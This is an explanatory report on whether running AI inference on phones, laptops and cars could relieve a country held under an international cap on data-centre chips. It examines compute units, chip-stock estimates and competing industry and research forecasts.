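# Running AI on phones, laptops and cars under a cap on data-centre chips

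## Chip caps, data-centre accelerators and AI that runs on a device

A chip cap limits the number of AI chips, or their total computing capacity, that a country may hold in its data centres. No international chip cap is in force. The idea appeals to people who want to slow AI development, because frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time, need thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and inspectors can find chips more easily than software. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) base a draft agreement on this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, though they concede that the political will to adopt it does not yet exist.

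Suppose a country's data centres hold as many AI chips as its cap allows, and demand for AI keeps growing. Its people own many millions of phones, laptops and cars, and many of these have processors with circuits for AI arithmetic. Some AI work could move from data centres to these devices. If enough of it moved, the cap would restrain the country less than its designers intended, and they would have to decide whether phones count towards it.

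There is pressure to look for other hardware even without a cap. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, finds that demand for AI-written text appears to be growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity of the world's chips to produce it grows about 3.4-fold. The demand figure is uncertain because it rests on proxies such as the volume of text that Google's services process, and nobody outside the companies knows how large the models behind that volume are.

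### Models, tokens and parameters

A language model consists mostly of parameters, which are numbers learned from data. Training sets those numbers, and for a large model it occupies thousands of chips for weeks. Inference means running the finished model to get answers. When people talk about moving AI onto phones, they nearly always mean inference, which is only part of what data-centre accelerators do. Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI used about half of its computing in 2025 for inference and the rest for research and training.

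Models read and write text in tokens, pieces that are often shorter than a word. Some large models use only a fraction of their parameters for any given token, called the active parameters. Producing one token takes roughly two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each active parameter. The inactive parameters need no arithmetic for that token but still take up space, since the machine must keep the whole model where the chip can read it.

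Memory is the first obstacle on a small device. The memory a model needs, in bytes, is its number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. *Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a LLaMA model with 70 billion parameters, which needs about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. A single Nvidia H100, a leading data-centre chip of 2022, has 80 gigabytes. Quantization shrinks a model by storing each parameter less precisely, in fewer bits. The same formula gives the following sizes for three models of very different scale.

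| Model | Parameters | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Nano, larger version (Google, for phones) | 3.25 billion | 6.5 GB | 1.6 GB |
| LLaMA 70B (Meta) | 70 billion | 140 GB | 35 GB |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot AI, for data centres) | 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 500 GB |

These figures cover only the parameters. A model also needs working memory, which grows with the length of the conversation.

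### Accelerators and NPUs

An accelerator is a chip specialised for the parallel arithmetic of AI. Here it means a data-centre chip, such as Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, Google's TPU or Amazon's Trainium. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, and the H100 cost about $34,000 at release. The most expensive component of such a chip is its high-bandwidth memory, a fast, scarce type of memory in the same package as the processor.

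A neural processing unit, or NPU, does the same sort of arithmetic as a data-centre accelerator, on a far smaller scale. It is usually one block of the main chip in a phone, laptop or car. It shares memory and power with the rest of the device, and in a phone that power comes from a battery. Phones and laptops can also run models on their graphics processors.

### One request on a phone and in a data centre

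A person wants a summary of a long document. The request has 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, the profile Epoch AI uses for general chatbot traffic. On a phone with the larger Gemini Nano model, the steps are as follows.

1. A small program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens and swaps each one for a number.
2. The phone loads the model's parameters from storage into memory, unless they are there already.
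3. The processor runs all 8,000 input tokens through the model in parallel. Engineers call this stage prefill. It takes about 52 trillion operations (2 × 3.25 billion × 8,000), plus some for relating the tokens to one another. The phone saves the intermediate results in a store called the key-value cache, so that it need not work them out again.
4. The model produces the first token of the summary, takes that token as new input, produces the second, and so on a thousand times. This stage is decoding. Each round needs only about 6.5 billion operations, but the processor has to read the parameters from memory again every time.
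5. The tokenizer turns the new tokens back into words on the screen.

When an AI model runs on a phone, no data leaves it and requests work without a signal. They also use no data-centre chips, which is why on-device AI matters for a cap on those chips.

If the person uses a cloud service instead, the phone sends the text over the network to the provider, whose software passes the request to a group of accelerators. In Epoch AI's worked example, that group is a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips with 13.4 terabytes of fast memory between them, running Kimi K2.6. The rack goes through the same prefill and decoding stages as the phone, but with a model about 300 times as large. It also batches requests, processing many people's at once so that one reading of the parameters serves them all. Each person's key-value cache takes up about 280 megabytes. Epoch AI adjusted its calculation to match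 111 real test runs on Nvidia hardware and estimates that one such rack produces about 400,000 tokens a second. The provider sends the summary back a few words at a time.

Many products run AI both on the device and in data centres. Apple Intelligence, as Chen and colleagues describe it, runs its models on the iPhone, iPad or Mac where possible and sends heavier requests to servers. This is hybrid routing, in which a small local model handles the requests it can and a data centre handles the rest. A country under a cap would probably end up with some version of it, because otherwise people would have only the small model.

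### Units of computing capacity

Makers of phones and laptops advertise their NPUs in TOPS, trillions of operations a second. The figure means little without the bit length of the numbers, because a chip gets through short numbers faster than long ones. As a rough rule, halving the bits doubles the speed. US export rules deal with this by using total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies the two together:

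TPP = operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the numbers

A multiplication and an addition count as two operations. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and about 1,980 trillion on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 15,840 at either precision (990 × 16 or 1,980 × 8). Both speeds are "dense", meaning that the chip does all of the arithmetic. Data sheets sometimes print a figure twice as high, which assumes that the chip can skip half the numbers because they are zero, so anyone comparing chips needs to check which figure is given.

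An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, or a TPP of 15,840. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, converts other chips by dividing their peak dense speed on 8-bit numbers by that of the H100. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion also works for chips in devices. An NPU with a true 40 TOPS at 8 bits would have a TPP of 320, so about fifty of them would match one H100 on paper.

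Epoch AI itself calls the H100-equivalent an imperfect proxy, since it reflects peak arithmetic speed and leaves out memory, the connections between chips and software quality. For inference, the gap between this measure and actual output is large. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold over a year in which raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each H100-equivalent therefore delivered nearly 1.8 times as much agent work at the end of the year as at the start. A country at its cap could get some of the same relief without using phones, by swapping old accelerators for newer ones of equal TPP.

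### What a chip cap would limit

Negotiators could write a chip cap in several ways, each treating devices differently. A cap by chip type would list particular models or count only chips above a performance line. An ordinary phone chip would fall far below any line meant for accelerators. A cap by place would cover whatever chips sit inside data centres, or inside buildings above a certain size or power supply. It would leave out phones, but a warehouse full of desktop computers would be a harder case. Negotiators could also set a single national total in H100-equivalents, and the effect on devices would then depend on whether the definition of an AI chip included NPUs. All of these differ from the US export rules, which restrict the sale of advanced chips to China and some other countries but do not limit how many a country may own.

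Any cap would start from an estimate of how many chips exist. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated the world's cumulative stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Epoch's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, published in May 2026, gives a higher figure of roughly 20 million sold by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running at that date if data centres take three months to install the chips they buy, or about 12 million if they take six. A cap on the chips a country holds would therefore cover at least a quarter more chips than a cap on the chips it runs.

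Chip companies seldom publish exact sales, so Epoch AI estimates them from revenue, prices and analysts' reports, and most of its uncertainty ranges span about a factor of two. The stock has also grown considerably since then. Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and its *Data Insights* reports that shipments of Google's TPUs alone came to 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. If the total stock grew in 2026 at the 2.6-fold rate that Li gives for computing capacity, it would, by extrapolation, reach around 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year.

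The estimate covers only data-centre chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* limits it to the flagship AI chips of Amazon, AMD, Cambricon, Google, Huawei and Nvidia, and leaves out Nvidia's gaming graphics cards and self-driving-car chips. Phone and laptop processors do not appear in it either. Any hardware that might take over work from a capped data centre would therefore have to be counted separately from the 20 million.

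The stock is also unevenly distributed between countries. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, drawing on customs records and domestic production, reports that 72% of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Out of 20 million H100-equivalents, that is roughly 14 million and 2 million. An equal cap of, say, 5 million each would force the United States to give up almost two thirds of its accelerators, while China could more than double its own. The United States would therefore have a strong motive to move work onto devices, while China would have almost none for a while.

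How far devices could weaken a chip cap depends on the answers to three questions.

- How much work can move? This is a matter of how fast phones, laptops, cars and desktop computers can run a model, how many of them are available, and what share of the load on data centres is work of a kind that a device could do.
- What can small models do? A phone may produce tokens quickly enough and still give worse answers than a frontier model, in which case people will go on sending their harder requests to a data centre.
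- What must be counted? If devices can take over only light tasks, a cap might safely ignore them. If someone could gather them in large numbers, or if one desktop machine could do the work of an accelerator, the wording of the cap would have to cover them.

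## The case that devices can relieve a chip cap

The fullest argument for moving AI work onto people's own machines is in *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference*, a November 2025 post by Dunnmon, Narayan and colleagues on a Stanford research group's site. It urges the United States to compete with China by using the processors in its laptops and desktops. The post does not discuss a chip cap, and it supports keeping US export controls, but much of its reasoning also applies under a cap because it concerns getting more AI out of hardware a country already owns.

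### Gross Domestic Intelligence

Dunnmon and colleagues define a country's Gross Domestic Intelligence (GDI), by analogy with gross domestic product, as the total useful output of its AI systems:

GDI = IPW × min(PA, PC)

- IPW, intelligence per watt, is how much useful work models do for each unit of power. Better chips raise it, and so do better models.
- PA is the power a country can actually deliver to AI hardware. It depends on power stations, but also on transmission lines, substations and grid connections.
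- PC is the power that all the country's AI chips would draw if they ran flat out, so it stands for the amount of hardware.

The formula takes the smaller of PA and PC because running AI requires both chips and electricity. The paper calls a country with spare power "compute-bound" and one with spare chips "energy-bound". It classes China as compute-bound, since export controls keep the country from buying the best accelerators and Huawei made only a few hundred thousand advanced AI chips in 2025. It classes the United States as energy-bound, since data centres there wait in long queues for grid connections. Opposition and worries about electricity prices have also led US developers to cancel $18 billion of projects and delay another $46 billion.

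Running AI on American personal computers would raise all three terms. PC goes up because there are more chips. PA goes up because homes and offices already have grid connections. IPW goes up because a small model can answer an easy question with less energy than a frontier model. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025), an earlier paper from the same group by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, reports that small local models correctly answered 88.7% of single-turn chat and reasoning queries. The change needs only software, so it could happen much faster than building new power lines.

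They estimate that the United States has 70–80 million AI-capable PCs and Macs. They say using them would add 30–40% to the country's usable inference capacity and raise GDI roughly 2–4-fold for single-turn chat and reasoning queries.

### How the authors reach 30–40%

The post's formula is in watts, but its 30–40% figure comes from a footnote that compares arithmetic speed. The post doesn't give the PCs' power draw.

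| | Machines | Assumed speed of each, at 8 bits | Total | In H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US data-centre accelerators | 14 million | 2,000 TOPS | 28 billion TOPS | 14 million |
| US AI-capable PCs and Macs | 70 million | 150 TOPS | 10.5 billion TOPS | 5.3 million |

Dividing 10.5 by 28 gives 37.5%. This comparison is more useful for a chip cap, because negotiators would probably count operations rather than watts.

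The figure for accelerators looks sound, since it matches the roughly 14 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI's data imply for the United States at the end of 2025. The number of PCs is a rougher estimate. It combines about 40 million Macs, 20–25 million Windows machines with Nvidia RTX graphics cards and 10–15 million other PCs with NPUs, all inferred from market research. It leaves out phones, tablets and games consoles, so the total for all devices would be higher.

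The average of 150 TOPS per PC is the least well-supported number. The paper gives it as a central value and does not break it down by type of machine. A good gaming card is much faster, and an ordinary laptop's NPU is much slower. If the average were 40 TOPS, the PCs would add 10% instead of 37.5%.

The calculation also assumes that every PC runs at full speed around the clock. With hybrid routing, a PC handles its owner's requests and sits idle between them. Using the rest of its capacity would require running other people's requests on it, which is a different and more difficult scheme.

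This simplified comparison understates how much the PCs could add to inference, because it measures them against all American accelerators, including those busy with training and research. If companies generally split their chips as OpenAI did in 2025, with about half for inference, the PCs would add about 75% to that half.

### How the authors reach 2–4-fold

The larger claim depends mostly on the size of the models. According to another footnote, the paper assumes that data centres run Qwen3-235B-A22B, which has 22 billion active parameters, and that PCs run GPT-OSS-20B, which has 3.6 billion. The small model therefore needs about a sixth as much arithmetic per query. The paper then treats GDI as the number of queries the country can answer.

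Suppose a share *s* of queries goes to the PCs. The data centres handle the rest, so they can support 1/(1 − *s*) times as many queries in total as before. The PCs have 37.5% of the data centres' capacity, and their model needs 6.1 times less computing per query, so they can support a total of 0.375 × 6.1/*s* times as many. The lower of these two limits applies. The paper sets *s* at 88.7% multiplied by the accuracy of the router, the program that decides where each query goes.

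The last column below uses the same assumptions but leaves out the PCs, so the data centres run the small model for the easy queries.

| Router accuracy | Share of queries sent to the small model | Gain if PCs run the small model (the authors' estimate) | Gain if data centres run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 53% | 2.1-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 80% | 71% | 3.2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| 100% | 89% | 2.6-fold | 3.9-fold |

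So most of the gain comes from using a smaller model, which data centres can do without PCs. With a perfect router, data centres do better alone, because the paper's scheme sends every easy query to the PCs, which run out of capacity. A country that used both sensibly would get at most 37.5% more from its PCs than from small models in data centres. The method's gain also peaks at about 3.4 times and never reaches fourfold.

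A capped country's data centres would have strong reason to use small models for easy queries anyway, so the 30–40% figure is a better guide to what devices could add than the 2–4-fold one.

### From scarce electricity to scarce chips

Under a cap that restrains a country, chips run short before electricity does. With the equal cap of 5 million H100-equivalents from the earlier example, the United States would have grid connections for about 14 million H100-equivalents but chips for only 5 million, so it would immediately go from energy-bound to compute-bound. GDI would then equal IPW × PC, and more electricity would not raise it.

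This removes one of the paper's arguments, that devices make more power available, but strengthens another. In theory, the 5.3 million H100-equivalents in American PCs would slightly exceed the country's permitted stock of accelerators. The cap would also keep that stock fixed while people continued to buy new laptops. Without a cap, if the American stock grew 2.6-fold in 2026, the same PCs would now equal only about 15% of it.

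Consumer chips' lower energy efficiency would also matter less under a cap. Dunnmon and colleagues concede that data-centre accelerators deliver at least 1.4 times as much intelligence per watt as consumer chips running the same model. That is a drawback where electricity is short, but a country under a chip cap would have spare electricity.

The argument applies to a cap only if two further conditions hold. The first is that the cap's legal terms do not count the chips in devices. If they did, a country would have to give up an accelerator for every fifty or so laptops with 40-TOPS NPUs.

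Data-centre accelerators freed by moving inference to devices could do any AI work, including training. Suppose a country with 5 million H100-equivalents uses half for inference, and devices take on half of that work. Another 1.25 million H100-equivalents become available for training and research, an increase of 50%. The plan's listed benefits include "freeing up scarce training capacity", but for someone who wants a cap to slow frontier AI development, this would be the main danger.

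The same reasoning ought to apply to China, which is already short of accelerators. Dunnmon and colleagues regard local devices as an advantage that China cannot easily copy, partly because Huawei's consumer chips are less efficient than Apple's and AMD's. But efficiency matters less where electricity is plentiful, as they say it is in China.

### Companies that favour the shift

Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, has called intelligence packed onto a device's own chip "the biggest threat to a data center". Benzinga reported the remark, from a podcast interview, in *Perplexity CEO Says On-Device AI Threatens Data Centers* in January 2026.

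Perplexity then announced hybrid routing software for PCs at the Computex trade fair in June 2026. The software sends simple jobs such as summarising and formatting to the PC and multi-step reasoning to the cloud, according to The Next Web's *Perplexity built an “air-traffic controller”*. The Decoder's *Perplexity announces hybrid AI system that decides what runs locally* adds that sensitive files, such as health records, stay on the PC, and that Perplexity expects the shift to local processing to reduce the need for centralised computing.

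Perplexity would profit if it is right, because it relies largely on other companies' frontier models and saves money on each task that runs on a customer's PC. It announced the product alongside Intel, which sells PC processors. Perplexity is also still buying data-centre capacity. Three months before the announcement, it signed a multiyear contract for dedicated clusters of Nvidia chips to run inference, according to Axios' *Perplexity inks deal to use CoreWeave's data centers* (2026).

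Companies that make or design chips for devices make a similar argument. Arm's *Why AI is Moving to the Edge Faster Than You Think* describes AI's centre of gravity as moving from the cloud to devices. Qualcomm, which makes phone processors, has argued for the shift since at least January 2024, when Qualcomm (2024) cited an estimate by Tirias Research. It found that moving 20% of generative AI work to devices, or to a mix of device and cloud, would cut the annual cost of the world's AI data centres by $15 billion. That is also about 20% of the $76 billion total projected for 2028. The estimate thus assigns an average cost to the work that moves, although the work that suits a phone is likely to be the cheapest.

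Even Qualcomm does not expect devices to replace data centres. In February, it predicted that training and "deep reasoning" would keep growing in the cloud, while perception and personal tasks would run on devices (Qualcomm, 2026).

### The Access Partnership report

Access Partnership's *AI beyond data centers* (2025) recommends moving AI work to phones, PCs and other devices. The consultancy projects that by 2030 global demand for inference will reach 32.8 "QFLOPs" a year, while data centres will supply only 14.1. The gap of 18.7 is about 130% of the planned supply, and closing it with data centres alone would cost an extra $2.8 trillion.

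A QFLOP is 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. The report's figures make sense only as yearly totals. It describes the unit as a rate per second, but that would make the gap equal to 19 quadrillion H100s. As a yearly total, the gap equals about 600 million H100s running non-stop. Filling it with devices would take about 30 billion NPUs of 40 TOPS each, also running non-stop, or more than three for every person alive. The report treats the entire gap as work that could move to devices, without estimating how much they could do.

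The demand figure is doubtful as well. The appendix assumes 25 QFLOPs for generative AI in 2030, puts this at 40% of all AI demand, and then subtracts 10–25% for training. Taken literally, those figures give 47–56 QFLOPs for inference, not 32.8.

The report also states that running AI on devices cuts power use by up to 90%. Its source is a news story, Axios' *Moving AI compute to phones massively reduces power use, study finds* (2025), about experiments by researchers at the University of California, Riverside, in partnership with Qualcomm. They ran six models on phones with Qualcomm chips and in the cloud. The phones used 75–95% less power but ran every model more slowly. Qualcomm's *Shifting AI inference from the cloud to your phone* (2025) acknowledges that the study was small and that its cloud servers were not optimised. These limitations probably explain why the result conflicts with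 the finding that accelerators are at least 1.4 times as efficient on the same model. ITIF (2025), a think tank in Washington, repeats the figure as a 90% cut in AI's total power consumption.

Neither the report nor its press release names a funder. Ten months later the consultancy, Access Partnership, published a similar study of South Korea, *From Cloud to Edge* (2026), which projects an 86% shortfall in the country's inference capacity by 2030. Qualcomm commissioned that study, according to its cover, but according to a disclaimer it supplied no additional data and does not endorse the estimates. This does not prove that Qualcomm funded the 2025 report.

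### The argument in four premises

Applied to a chip cap, the case comes down to four premises, and it needs all of them.

1. **Idle capacity exists.** The devices in a country can do enough AI work to matter beside its permitted accelerators, and the cap does not count them. The estimate of 5.3 million H100-equivalents in American PCs supports this, but it measures peak arithmetic speed and assumes that every machine is always available.
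2. **Small models suffice.** For a large share of what people ask of AI, a model that fits on their device gives an answer they will accept. The evidence that Dunnmon and colleagues use covers single questions and answers. It does not cover agents that work for hours.
3. **Work can be routed.** Software can tell which requests the small model will get right, quickly and before a data centre has done the work. The authors' own estimates allow for routers that are anywhere from 60% to 100% accurate.
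4. **Data centres are relieved.** Moving a request to a device frees a worthwhile amount of accelerator time. If the requests that move are short and easy, devices could answer most of a country's questions and still free only a small part of its accelerators.

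## The case that data centres will keep nearly all AI work

Like Dunnmon and colleagues, the consultancy Deloitte started from the growth of inference, but it came to the opposite conclusion. In late 2025, it predicted that inference would make up about two-thirds of all AI computing in 2026, up from a third in 2023 and half in 2025. It expected almost all of this to run in data centres or on expensive servers that companies own, and very little on phones and PCs.

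Those company servers use the same accelerators as data centres. A server with about eight accelerators costs $300,000 to $500,000, and Deloitte expected firms to spend over $50 billion on such equipment in 2026. A chip cap that applied only to large data centres would not cover this equipment.

### Deloitte's reasons

**NPUs are weak.** The NPU in a phone or PC is worth anywhere from a few dollars to a few tens of dollars. Deloitte thinks NPUs can do only "one-shot" inference, such as summarising an email.

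**Long reasoning takes far more computing.** Many models now work through a problem at length before they answer, or try several answers and pick the best. Deloitte calls this "long thinking" and estimates that it takes more than 100 times as much computing as a simple request.

**Post-training also favours data centres.** Developers improve a model after its first round of training, for example by rewarding it for good answers, and they do this mostly on large accelerators. Deloitte estimates that post-training, in aggregate, uses 30 times as much computing as the original training.

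**Vendors aren't interested in hybrid designs.** In what Deloitte calls a "land-rush phase", companies compete for customers and worry less about cutting costs.

The argument about long reasoning matters most for a chip cap. Suppose nine requests in ten are simple, and the tenth needs 100 times as much computing. The simple requests then use 9/109, or about 8%, of the total, so moving them all to phones would free only about 8% of the accelerators a country uses for inference. The one-in-ten ratio is invented for illustration, but it shows how long reasoning can take up most of the computing even if, as Deloitte also says, it is overkill for most consumer uses.

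Deloitte's numbers are weaker than its reasoning. The multiples of 30 and 100 both come from an article by Nvidia, which sells the accelerators. The two-thirds share comes from an article by Rodrigo Liang, then head of the AI chip company SambaNova. However, the share for 2025 agrees with Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI.

### What Apple, Google and Microsoft run on devices

Companies' products are better evidence than a forecast. The provider of an AI feature pays for the chips and electricity when it runs on a server, while the phone's owner pays for them when it runs on a phone. Apple, Google and Microsoft therefore have good reason to run features on the device whenever the results are acceptable.

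| | Language models on the device | Work done on the device | Work sent to servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 3 billion parameters; on some devices 20 billion, with 1–4 billion active | Dictation, spoken voices | Image generation, complex reasoning, agents that use tools |
| Google (Pixel phones) | Gemini Nano 4, in versions of roughly 2 and 4 billion "effective" parameters | Transcription, translation, summaries, suggested replies, scam warnings during calls | Image generation, enhancement of low-light video, part of the Gemini Intelligence assistant |
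| Microsoft (Copilot+ PCs) | Phi Silica, 3.3 billion parameters at launch | Summaries, rewriting, short texts, image generation and editing | Planning and the harder tasks in its coding agent |

Apple is the most telling case, because Google and Microsoft also sell cloud AI and so have some reason to keep work there. Apple makes most of its money from devices, and it has put effort into fitting a large model onto them. A model with 20 billion parameters takes up 10 GB even at 4 bits per parameter, too much for the working memory of most phones. Apple stores the whole model in flash, alongside photos and apps, and loads only the parts that suit the request. Flash is too slow to swap parts for every token, so the model selects them when it reads the prompt and updates the selection from time to time. Only some Apple devices can run it, according to *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices*, which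 gave autumn 2026 as the release date.

Apple sends complex reasoning and agentic work to a server model called AFM 3 Cloud Pro. Apple's other server models run on chips of its own design, but this one runs on Nvidia accelerators in Google's data centres, and a chip cap would count those accelerators.

Apple's tests also suggest that its main server model has improved more than its on-device model. Human graders preferred the new 3-billion-parameter on-device model to its 2025 predecessor on 45.6% of prompts, and the predecessor on 23.3%. For the main server model, the figures were 64.7% and 8.7%. Apple reports no direct comparison between the device and server models, but if the server model was already better, the gap has probably widened.

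Google divides the work in a similar way. It builds Gemini Nano 4 on two of its openly available models, E2B and E4B. The sample tasks for these models in *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview* (Chou and Chang, 2026) are short: deciding whether a comment breaks a forum's rules, working out how much to save from each paycheck, or finding the right time for a reminder. Google (2026) reports that some version of Gemini Nano was available on over 140 million devices by April 2026.

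Google's August 2026 phones use their faster AI processor to remove "um" from dictated text, translate podcasts and find relevant details in the owner's messages, according to Android Authority's *The Tensor G6's new TPU is secretly the best Pixel 11 upgrade* (2026). But many of the most prominent features still depend on the cloud and require a paid subscription for full use.

Microsoft runs image generation on the PC's NPU, according to its *Windows Copilot+ AI components*, while Apple and Google leave it to servers. The standard language model on Windows PCs is Phi Silica. *Microsoft Aion Instruct* (Al-Joundi, 2026) sets out a plan to replace it with a newer model, Aion Instruct. The new model has 2.3 billion parameters (Faisal, 2026, *Microsoft Ships Aion Instruct, a 2.3B Open Model*), fewer than the launch size VentureBeat gives for Phi Silica. Microsoft says Aion Instruct is faster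 than the similar model it replaced in the Edge browser, with comparable quality on everyday tasks.

Microsoft has also announced Aion Plan, a bigger local model for PCs that can run it. It has 14 billion parameters, reasons through problems and can manage files and direct other agents. Microsoft's *Build 2026* (2026) describes the intended division of work as "frontier models tackle frontier problems, while everything else runs locally at scale". In GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding tool, a cloud agent plans the work, judges how hard each task is and hands suitable ones to a model on the developer's machine.

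### How the forecast held up in 2026

No one has published a measurement of how much of the world's AI computing happens on devices, so Deloitte's main prediction can't be checked directly. The product evidence supports the prediction, since all three companies kept their most demanding work on servers. Data-centre capacity also kept growing fast, according to Epoch AI.

Even the best-sounding figure for on-device AI implies only a small saving in data-centre chips. A speaker at Qualcomm's 2025 Snapdragon Summit said that Copilot+ PCs were performing up to 1.4 trillion "AI inference operations" a month. The AI podcast publisher TWIML, which reported the figure, called it a significant volume of work kept out of data centres. The saving depends on what counts as an operation. If each one produced a single token from a model the size of Phi Silica, the total would be about 9 × 10²¹ arithmetic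 operations a month, which two H100s could do at full speed. If each one produced a 1,000-token answer, the work would take about 1,800 H100s. Real servers run well below full speed, so the number of chips saved would be several times higher, but still tiny beside the world's stock of roughly 20 million.

Deloitte was less accurate about hybrid designs, since vendors clearly do care about hybrid routing now. Besides Perplexity's software for PCs and the new GitHub Copilot feature, Microsoft is adding hybrid features to Windows. Bowden (2026), in *Windows 11's Hybrid Intelligence features will breathe new life into Copilot+ PCs*, describes these as a revival after "a period of stagnation".

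The claim that devices can handle only one-shot tasks is also becoming outdated. Aion Plan is meant for multi-step work, and Deloitte mentioned a reasoning model that could run on PCs, though it doubted how many people would want one. Microsoft announced Aion Plan in June, but in September a report it had commissioned still described the model as arriving "in the coming months".

### Why phones' AI chips do so little

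Phone makers improve their NPUs every year. *The Pixel 11 series* (Boone and Rathi, 2026) reports that Google's Pixel 11 has 50% more AI computing power than its predecessor, and Qualcomm says its latest NPU processes prompts up to 50% faster with 4-bit models. Users have seen less benefit than these figures suggest. Android Authority complains in *It's been 8 years of phone AI chips* (2026) that, eight years after Huawei put the first NPU in a phone, people still have only a small set of AI features, chosen mostly by Google.

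The article mainly blames software:

- Each chip maker has its own NPU design and programming tools, so app developers have had to adapt and tune their software separately for each one. On desktop computers, most AI developers use Nvidia's CUDA platform.
- Google tried to fix this with a common Android interface, NNAPI. It gave developers one set of commands but left speed and reliability to each chip maker's own software, and Google has since deprecated it.
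- Samsung withdrew its NPU tools altogether.
- As of January 2026, Google offered outside developers only experimental access to the AI processor in its own Pixel phones.

Many developers gave up on NPUs and used cloud models, or the few small models that Google and other large companies provide. Google's newer software, LiteRT, could help because a developer prepares a model once and LiteRT picks the best processor on each phone, from the main processor, the graphics processor and the NPU. Since mid-2026 it has also worked with the Pixel's AI processor, through tools still in beta.

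The NPU may not matter much anyway. Arm's latest phone processors run some AI tasks up to four times faster without one, and Microsoft has begun to let PCs with a fast enough Nvidia graphics card run some features that used to need an NPU (Allan, 2026, *Microsoft might be trimming AI excesses, but make no mistake*).

If software keeps these chips idle, better software could free a lot of capacity, which would strengthen the case for devices. Software is a plausible obstacle for independent apps, such as transcription or photo editing, but it doesn't explain why Apple sends complex reasoning to a data centre. Apple designs the chip, the operating system and the programming tools for its phones, so it has all the access it wants to its own NPU. The more likely limits are the size of model that the phone can hold and how fast the phone can run it.

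### Would a cap change the companies' choices?

Supporters of on-device AI can reasonably reply that all of this happened while companies could keep buying more accelerators. A company will use a server if the better answer is worth the cost. A binding chip cap would make server time scarcer and more expensive, so the company would accept a slightly worse answer from a phone more often. Deloitte's own explanation is consistent with this. If vendors neglected hybrid designs because they were racing to expand, they would presumably pay more attention to them once a cap limited that expansion.

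Cost already appears to matter. In October 2026, Microsoft said its new PCs would lower customers' costs by running AI on the device, according to The Information's *Microsoft Debuts Nvidia-Powered PCs with On-Device AI, Following Apple’s Breakout Hit*. The Apple product in the headline is the Mac Mini, a small desktop computer that has become popular for running models locally.

It is less clear how much devices save. Shrout (2026) says in *Unmetered Intelligence*, the September report that Microsoft commissioned, that companies can cut inference costs by a factor of 5 to 10 compared with sending everything to a frontier model in the cloud. But that figure combines the savings from sending easy work to cheaper models, caching (reusing earlier results) and batching, none of which requires a laptop.

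But Shrout also cites a rise in businesses' spending on access to cloud models, from about $3.5 billion in late 2024 to $8.4 billion by mid-2025, even as the price per token fell. Customers who more than double their spending in under a year may accept quite large price rises before they settle for a small model.

A higher price would probably move some kinds of work to devices much sooner than others. Image generation is a good candidate to move early, because Microsoft already runs it on PCs while Apple and Google use servers. Companies could also move more summaries and translations to devices with little loss of quality. For long reasoning and agents, a higher price would give companies more reason to build better small models, but the phones people already own would have the same memory as before. Aion Plan needs about 7 GB for its parameters at 4 bits, more than four times as much as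 the 3-billion-parameter model that Apple puts on its phones.

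## How much AI work phones and laptops can do

Phones are so numerous that their combined arithmetic speed looks enormous. Jarich, in *What Does Elon Musk Think About AI on Smartphones?*, compares an assumed 5 billion smartphones at 40 TOPS each with 5 million Nvidia H200s at 4,000 TOPS each, which gives the phones ten times the combined speed. The 4,000 TOPS figure is double the H200's dense speed because it includes operations the chip skips when values are zero. At the dense speed of 1,980 TOPS, which is the same for the H100, the phones would equal about 100 million H100s, or five times the world's stock at the end of 2025.

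Jarich, who heads the research firm GSMA Intelligence, offers this as a thought experiment and raises two objections to it. The first is that very few phones have high-end AI chips. The second, which matters more, is that phone NPUs and data-centre chips are good at different things.

### The TPP of a phone

Phone chips vary a good deal in speed, and so in TPP. The first four rows below use ratings listed by Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Mobile Language Model via Speculative Decoding and NPU-Coordinated Execution*. The last uses a measurement by Cai, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your NPU Ready for LLMs?*

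| Phone chip | Speed at 8 bits (TOPS) | TPP | Phones to match one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualcomm Snapdragon 8 Gen 3 | 73 | 584 | 27 |
| MediaTek 9300 | 60 | 480 | 33 |
| Apple A18 | 35 | 280 | 57 |
| Huawei Kirin 9000 | 16 | 128 | 124 |
| Qualcomm Snapdragon 8 Elite, measured | 16 | 129 | 123 |

The ratings are not very reliable. *LLM Inference at the Edge* (Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues, 2026) gives the Snapdragon 8 Gen 3 only 45 TOPS, and Cai and colleagues measured 16 TOPS on the matrix unit of its successor, the Snapdragon 8 Elite. They did not measure an H100 in the same way, so the last row may slightly understate how the phone compares. A flagship phone therefore has a rated TPP of roughly 300 to 600, and perhaps 130 in practice.

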